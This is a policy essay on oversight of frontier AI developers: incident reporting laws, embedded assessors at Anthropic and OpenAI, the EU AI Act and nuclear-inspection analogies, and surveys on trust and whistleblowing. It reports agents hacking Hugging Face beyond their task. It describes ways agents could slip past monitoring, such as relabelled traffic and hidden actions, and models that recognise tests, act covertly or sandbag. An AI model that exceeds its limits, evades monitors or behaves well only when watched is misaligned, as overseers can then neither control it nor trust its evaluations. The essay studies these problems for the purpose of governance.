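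Publishing details too early could help attackers. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised server software about a flaw on 6 July, before the public knew, giving the maker a chance to fix it. SB 53 goes much further by exempting incident reports from the state's public-records law indefinitely. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary without company names. There are so few developers that the summary may have to be vague to keep them anonymous. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act. A better rule might keep technical details secret until the flaw is fixed but publish the developer's name and the dates of the incident and the report.

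*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. Ziosi (2026) and the other contributors describe an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. They say California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is difficult with a threshold that the Hugging Face case did not reach, since the state would have little to check.

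Companies also fear that a report will be used against them in court. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August, and California's has opened an investigation. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing on 30 September at which METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public information about incidents, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. These aims can conflict, because stricter liability gives a company more to lose by reporting honestly.

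IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The European Commission offers less protection. It states only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and victims could still use the facts in it. Full immunity would be unfair to a company such as Hugging Face, which did nothing to cause the attack. A safe harbour could instead cover only the regulator's fines and leave victims free to claim damages.

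### A review board without enforcement power

On 18 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The board would examine significant cyber incidents affecting American organisations, identify their causes and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. It could not make rules or enforce them, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation.

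This follows the model of the US transport and chemical safety boards. The new board could examine subjects that OpenAI excluded from METR and Redwood's investigation, such as why staff allowed the June test to continue. How much it learned would depend on its access to a company's records, especially if the company did not want to cooperate.

The bill has some gaps. An agent that entered a foreign government's portal or an abandoned German wiki might fall outside the board's remit, even if an American company had built it. The board would have to learn about such incidents from the news unless a reporting duty covered them. A board within CISA would also be less independent than the transport board.

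The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022 under an order from President Biden. In 2024 the board published a report blaming Microsoft for avoidable errors that let hackers linked to China read American officials' email. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. Congress had not written that board into law. The ROOT CAUSE Act would establish the new one by law, which would make it harder to abolish, though a future administration could still leave its seats empty.

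## Who inspects AI developers

The board that the ROOT CAUSE Act would create could start work only after an incident. In the United States, the people who check AI developers before an incident mostly work at the developer's invitation. The developer negotiates what they may see and decides what to do about their findings.

### Anthropic and its business partner

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says he offered them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact secrets from the assessors' reports but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

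The idea had already had a small trial in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. That system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. The trial is good evidence that assessors inside a company can find faults that outsiders would miss. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a company would rather not fix a fault, because METR's report describes no procedure for a refusal.

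On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting company, would test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards for what embedded assessors should see or how they report, and no settled way to fund them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pool or from governments.

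Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to large firms, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. On the day Anthropic announced its choice of assessor, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an assessor independent. One of their minimum conditions, which Accenture doesn't appear to meet, was that the assessor should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.

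Anthropic is also talking to METR, which would use its own funds and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people can do this work, and many of them have some connection to a developer. Using several assessors is a partial remedy. The Accenture deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A second organisation could therefore repeat some of Accenture's tests, much as engineers re-measured the factory chimneys in Gujarat.

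### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators on the same day as Amodei. OpenAI had just finished a pilot of its own, separate from the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the company's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass their security limits.

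OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe their tasks:

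- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.
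- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo favours testing specific claims by the developer over giving a general verdict on its safety. At OpenAI it will examine four:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
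4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

This approach is useful because it makes claims that could be proved false, unlike a promise to take safety seriously. Apollo Research also had an interest in promoting it, because it could be hired to do the work. Apollo has a rule that bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation, but the rule does not cover Apollo's own interest in winning another contract.

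Critics say that the November agreements fall well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which quotes her, also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

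Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

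OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its frontier assurances lead says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, but the assessors need permission to talk to most employees and can't read their messages, which would be unusual restrictions for an employee. Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge but are still welcome because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

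The rules on publication are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, but readers would not know what was left out.

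### The October dismissals

Employees have another reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

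Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. On 8 October, all three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committee and others, saying that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and urging the company to keep working with outside assessors.

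OpenAI published its answer the next day, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not give more specific reasons, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

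Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly right. Someone whose job is to brief investigators could share more than company policy allows without meaning any harm. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR, but it was narrower than METR wanted. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals could still make employees more cautious, because nobody at the company can be sure how much it is safe to tell an assessor.

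### Seven questions for an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors should settle in advance. They recommend an answer to each:

1. *What should assessors examine?* At a minimum, the monitoring of the company's own AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use.
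2. *How should they gather information?* By testing systems, questioning staff and reading records, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request should give a reason.
3. *How long should they stay?* Continuously, because models and safeguards change so fast.
4. *When should they come, if they cannot stay?* On a regular schedule, and again after a serious incident or a major change.
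5. *What terms should apply?* Assessors should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and have legal protection for work within the agreed scope.
6. *What should they publish?* A detailed report at least every quarter, saying whether any redactions affect the conclusions.
7. *Who should hear about a serious problem?* A named senior employee, then the board if the problem remains unsolved. A government body should come later, as the practice matures.

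OpenAI's agreements come closest on the first question and are further off on the second and third. Apollo's four-month visit is long compared with the March and summer pilots, but OpenAI may change its models the week after it ends.

Several of the recommendations have drawbacks. If assessors can read internal messages, employees may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. An assessor who stays for years may become friendly with the people being assessed, which is why nuclear regulators rotate their resident inspectors. Unannounced visits give a truer picture of normal conditions but are difficult when every visitor needs vetting and a company laptop.

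The seventh answer is the weakest. While assessments are voluntary, a developer can refuse to host assessors or to let them take their concerns to a government. Charnock and colleagues accept that escalation outside the company may therefore be hard to establish. An embedded assessor can do no more about a dangerous training run than tell people at the company, who can decide to continue it.

### The White House Accord

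President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe its four layers. Each company agrees to have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The controls must cover unintended hacking by the company's own models.

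The Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a method of testing, so each company can pick its own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. But the Accord has had some influence, since OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under it. Because the companies made the same public promise, any that has no auditor can also expect questions.

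In June the president had also ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, was created on 4 October and is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

### Audits under state law

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, from 2028, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Each company will still choose its own auditor. A compliance audit can also show that a company did what its framework promised even if the framework was too weak.

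California's legislators have tried to improve AI auditors through a bill, AB 1405. Its 2025 version would create a public register in which auditors would have to enrol before doing audits required by state law. The public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A register helps to exclude auditors who have behaved badly, but it doesn't show which ones are competent.

SB 813 was more ambitious when it was introduced in 2025. It would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers a reason to compete for their business. The July 2026 draft, with its commission to write standards for auditors, relied less on such rewards.

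Recommendations made in California in November 2026 go further and call for compulsory verification and a means of emergency shutdown. The two measures belong together because a verifier who finds a serious fault can't do much about it unless an official has the power to order a shutdown, and that official needs to hear about the fault in time.

### The Commission's powers and the bills in Congress

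The European Commission already has the power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, in four steps:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if there may be a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code.
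3. It can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a risk, and can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores a request for measures.

In the EU, the inspector chooses what to examine, the EU pays for the inspection, and developers that refuse it can face large fines. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the European Commission to a danger. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must also use their own qualified independent evaluators.

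These powers have gaps. The Act provides for access to a model but not for inspectors who work inside the company, and it may not cover an agent that misbehaves during training in California until the developer releases the model. The Commission's known dealings with OpenAI over the German wiki began with a report from the company, so they don't show what happens when the Commission demands something a company doesn't want to give.

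American bills would assign inspection differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay a federally licensed verifier. Representative Gottheimer's bill would have NSA staff examine the model, but only shortly before release. That is too late to prevent an incident during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to run a compulsory testing programme and allow it to demand a model's code, training data and weights. A company that released an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experience of keeping secrets and testing dangerous technologies, but it would have less experience of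 AI than the companies it tested.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

National inspectors can't easily examine a developer in another country. Supporters of an international inspectorate usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that governments are not diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the declaration by counting and weighing the material, taking samples and comparing the results with the site's records. They leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

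Governments accepted this partly because it was limited. Charnock and colleagues note that routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" at declared sites, and that a government can send its own officials with the inspectors and must approve each inspector's appointment.

Iraq accepted these inspections throughout the 1980s, and the agency found no diversion of the material it was checking. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme with thousands of staff. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex the agency visited regularly, in undeclared buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

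The agency's powers then grew. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites. Inspectors began to wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away, and to use satellite images and intelligence from governments. A 1997 Additional Protocol requires governments that accept it to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also lets inspectors visit other places on 24 hours' notice, or any building on a nuclear site they are already visiting on as little as two hours' notice.

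The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force a country to admit its inspectors. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

OpenAI's agreement with METR resembles the older kind of nuclear inspection. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run that OpenAI selected. Even a perfect assessment of that run would not reveal agents misbehaving in a different project.

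AI is harder to inspect than uranium. A finished model can be copied in minutes without leaving the kind of traces that nuclear inspectors look for on surfaces, and its dangerous abilities can't be weighed as uranium can. The records an inspector needs may also contain methods that rivals want to steal, which gives both companies and governments a reason to refuse. But few developers train frontier models, and doing so takes a huge data centre, specialised chips from a handful of makers and enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors can also run thousands of tests on a copy of a model, which they can't do with a reactor. An international inspectorate would therefore have its best chance of success while a model is in training, and a much poorer one after copies have spread.

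### The case for each approach

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector may see | What the public sees | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Anthropic, in Accenture's case | Systems, staff and training, much as an employee would | Reports with limited redactions | Anthropic |
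| OpenAI's agreements | OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | Selected models, records and staff | Reports after redaction | OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | Unredacted records at any time | A redacted yearly audit | The Secretary of Commerce, temporarily |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The EU | Documents, the model and its source code | Business secrets stay confidential | The Commission |
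| Atomic energy agency | The agency, with the government's consent | Member states | Declared sites, and more under the Additional Protocol | Yearly conclusions | Nobody, but the Security Council may act |

Only state inspectors can overcome a developer's refusal. Every voluntary arrangement here lets the developer refuse something at some point, such as a request for records, an interview or a recommendation. An official with a legal right of entry doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. Governments can also hold classified information and order a developer to stop. But they struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, and a change of administration can leave an agency without members, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

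In 2026, while legislators were still drafting bills, the private assessor METR found real flaws at both Anthropic and OpenAI with one or two people and a few weeks at each company. Private assessors can also change their methods as quickly as the models change, and no president can dismiss them. They depend on the developer, which is a serious weakness, but a public body could reduce that dependence by choosing the assessor and collecting the fee, as in the Gujarat experiment.

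People who prefer liability argue that a court can see things no invited assessor can. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state can ask a judge to order the release of internal messages, including the sort that OpenAI's assessors can't read. But the threat of a lawsuit can discourage inspection. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that expects the same treatment may not want such a report written.

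The argument for federal restraint is that AI testing is still poorly understood. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, considers the science too new for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A law requiring today's tests could keep companies using the wrong ones for years, and might slow American developers but not their foreign rivals. Voluntary assessments are already producing methods that a later law could adopt. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the responsibility on each company, saying it should not release a product if it isn't confident the product is safe.

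This is a good argument against writing test methods into law, but a weaker one against a right of access, which would remain useful as the tests improved. Huang's advice also doesn't cover the main incidents of 2026. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

### When a model recognises the test

Even an inspector with complete access could be misled by a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each record was to come from a test. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro,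 scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and work by OpenAI and Apollo suggests that it does. They trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding effort or breaking rules. In their tests, one model, o3, went from taking such actions 13% of the time to 0.4%. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that this may confound the results. Some of the improvement could have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

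Suppose a model does something forbidden in 2% of real tasks, and an inspector gives it 500 test tasks. If the model can't tell tests from real tasks, the chance that the inspector sees no violation is about 1 in 24,000. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to 37%, and the inspector could report a clean result in good faith.

The best technical argument for embedded assessors is that records of ordinary use avoid some of this difficulty. Apollo's third claim, about subversion during internal use, and METR's study of the training run both depend on such records.

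But there is far too much of this material for people to read. METR and Redwood had to give much of their analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts to AI agents. Mother Jones quoted Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as later saying that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Investigators also relied on the models' written reasoning to work out why the agents had acted as they did. Korbak warned before his dismissal that developers are losing the ability to read that reasoning. If he is right, assessors could have every record they asked for and still not know why a model acted as it did.

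## What surveys say about whom people trust and whether staff report

Assessors who can't learn enough from a company's records have to ask its staff, who may be afraid to answer. If legislators want to send inspectors into the company, they need voters to accept the inspections. Surveys are the most direct evidence of whether staff are afraid to talk and whether voters would accept inspectors.

### Low trust in companies and in the government

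Few Americans trust AI companies to look after their safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults in late September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) found that 33% of adults in November had confidence in the leaders of technology companies, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. Demand Progress, a campaign group, found even less trust among 2,257 likely voters in December 2025. Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The group wants stricter rules and may have worded its question to favor that result, but the Quinnipiac and Pew surveys also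 found low trust.

The government does little better. In January 2026, 63% of 1,005 registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). Some of this distrust probably reflects opinions of the president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February the parties had swapped positions on whether the government could regulate AI effectively. People might rate an inspectorate with its own staff and fixed terms of office differently from whichever administration is in office.

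People who doubt the government still want it to do more to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed thought it had done too little, as did 58% of Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

People trust outside experts most when polls offer them as a choice. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, found that adults ranked international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific bodies above technology companies to decide how advanced AI develops. Officials would still need to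 act on what the experts found, even if voters preferred the experts.

### How the wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who give AI companies a leading role ranges from 16% to 54%, depending on the question. Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose one overseer (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Five months later, it asked how much responsibility each body should have (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The polling company Verasight asked one question in April (*91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated*, 2026) and a different one in June (*Americans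 want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

| Survey | Question | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, published September 2025, US adults | Who should test AI before release? | 37% | 48% | 72% |
| Balara, December 2025, 1,001 voters | Who should oversee AI? (one choice) | 28% | 61%, split between states, Congress and president | Not offered |
| Verasight, April 2026, 2,840 voters | Who should be responsible for AI safety? | 43% | 28% | 26% |
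| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 voters | Who should have "a great deal of responsibility"? (each rated separately) | 54% | 51% federal, 39% state | Not offered |
| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree over safety? | 16% | 49% | Not offered |

In the December Fox poll, far more people chose one of the three government options than chose the tech industry, which came first only because the government answers were split. "Responsible" is also ambiguous. Most people would call a driver responsible for driving safely and still expect the police to enforce the speed limit. Similarly, the 43% who named companies in April may have meant that safety is the companies' duty, and may still want an inspector to check. When Verasight described a disagreement in June, people preferred the government's decision by three to one, although Verasight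 sampled all adults rather than registered voters.

Surveys also differ on whether people prefer federal or state enforcement. In Annenberg's survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. In Fox's survey of voters, 26% chose the states and 24% chose Congress. Many people may trust a federal agency but not Congress. In October, MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported a Harris poll for a Harvard centre in which 74% of voters wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI, though the word "bipartisan" probably increased support.

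The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found in June 2026 that support for a ban on more powerful systems depended on the alternative offered. According to its report *The AI Safety Majority*, 21% of 1,007 likely voters chose a ban over compulsory safety standards, but 63% of the same voters chose a ban over no regulation. The institute also found that voters preferred compulsory review before release to voluntary review by nearly three to one. This result is more relevant to inspection because both options involved a review.

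Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or more. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public–private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list. The question also concerns who should run the systems, and people could want a private company to run an AI system and a state inspector to watch the company.

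### Popular measures and measured effects

In Verasight's June survey, 89% of adults supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. The question did not specify who would choose and pay the evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully after reforms that included changing who chose and paid them. A legislature could therefore enact the requirement these adults supported and still receive false reports.

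The evidence also offers little support for the public's preference for independent experts over government testers. In the best experiments on accidents, government inspectors prevented injuries. No comparable experiment has tested whether outside experts without legal powers do too.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the California lottery, inspections caused no detectable loss of jobs or sales, so the burden may be smaller than the question implies. It could also be much larger, as it was for nuclear builders who had to redo finished work when the rules changed. The pollsters did not say how long the delay would be, and support might fall if they did.

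Evidence better supports the public's demand for disclosure. In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents wanted companies to disclose their safety test results, and workplaces improved when OSHA named a nearby firm in a press release. But OSHA publicised its own inspectors' findings, whereas an AI company would be publishing the results of tests it had designed and run itself.

Polls can show whether a new inspectorate would have enough public support to survive attempts to cut its funding, but not whether any of these measures would prevent an accident, because respondents don't know that. Even strong support may be for work the inspectorate wouldn't do. Quinnipiac found that 52% of adults worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. An inspectorate that only checked whether agents stayed within their limits would address the less common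 concern.

### What experts agree on

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what companies developing human-level AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% at least somewhat agreed that the companies should adopt each of these practices: third-party audits of their models, risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

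This early agreement helps to explain why outside testing became a common proposal. It is weaker evidence of support for enforcement, since an expert who thinks a company should hire an auditor may oppose a law that requires it. Schuett and colleagues also chose whom to ask, and the 41 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic.

Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in the autumn of 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Just over half the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Experts at private companies distrusted companies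 less than those at universities did. Many experts evidently share the public's dilemma of wanting rules from a government they do not trust to write them.

### Hospital staff who file no reports

The largest surveys of whether staff report problems are of hospital workers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality collects the results of a standard questionnaire from hospitals that volunteer them. Its 2018 report covered 382,834 staff at 630 hospitals. On average, 55% of staff had filed no safety event reports in the previous 12 months.

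Some of these people had nothing to report, and some rarely dealt with patients. But fear was also common. The questionnaire included questions about whether staff felt their mistakes were held against them and whether they worried that mistakes went into their personnel files. Only 47% of answers to these and similar questions were favourable, the lowest score for any subject in the survey.

We can't tell from a survey how many of the 55% who reported nothing had seen something they should have reported. Inspectors at the US health department instead reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. They looked for harm caused by the patients' care, then asked each hospital whether its reporting system had recorded it. In a 2012 report, they estimated that staff had reported only 14% of the cases. Hospital administrators said staff had not recognised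 most of the unreported cases as something to report. A second review, of patients from October 2018, found that hospitals had captured about half of the harm, though the two reviews may not have measured this in quite the same way.

These results suggest two remedies. A safe harbour could help a nurse who fears punishment, but not one who thinks an infection after surgery is just bad luck. The second nurse needs a clear list of what to report. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board and let the test continue may have been more like the second nurse.

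### Boeing employees and airline pilots

Congress ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture after the two 737 MAX crashes. A panel of 24 experts from government, airlines, manufacturers and trade unions read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and interviewed more than 250 people across six Boeing sites. It published its report in February 2024.

The panel found a gap at Boeing between what senior managers said about safety culture and what other employees understood. The company had several ways to report a safety concern, and employees were unsure which to use and when. Some interviewees doubted that the company would protect people who spoke up. Because the panel did not interview a random sample, it could not estimate how many employees felt this way. But interviews are better than a questionnaire at explaining why employees don't use a reporting channel. A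 survey that asked only about fear could easily have missed the confusion the panel described.

Boeing later said that use of its internal reporting channel had risen several-fold in early 2024. During those months, the panel's report came out, a piece of the fuselage blew off a MAX in flight, and Boeing urged its staff to come forward. The increase could reflect growing trust, growing alarm or both.

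Staff surveys can also estimate how often incidents happen, without waiting for anyone to report them. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA's contractors telephoned more than 20,000 pilots and asked how many bird strikes, near collisions and other incidents they had experienced recently. When the Associated Press requested the results, NASA refused, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines. It released an edited version at the end of 2007, after members of Congress objected. A later review by the National Academies found weaknesses in the sampling and the questions, so the incident rates were of limited use. NASA's refusal shows that an organisation can have its own reasons to withhold alarming survey results, even if it has no power to punish the people who answered.

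### Employees of AI companies

No comparable survey of staff at a frontier developer seems to be public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Six signed anonymously. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The letter and the researchers' statements are evidence that some employees are afraid, but the people involved had strong views and personal experience of a dispute, so we can't tell from their accounts whether 5% of staff are afraid or most of them.

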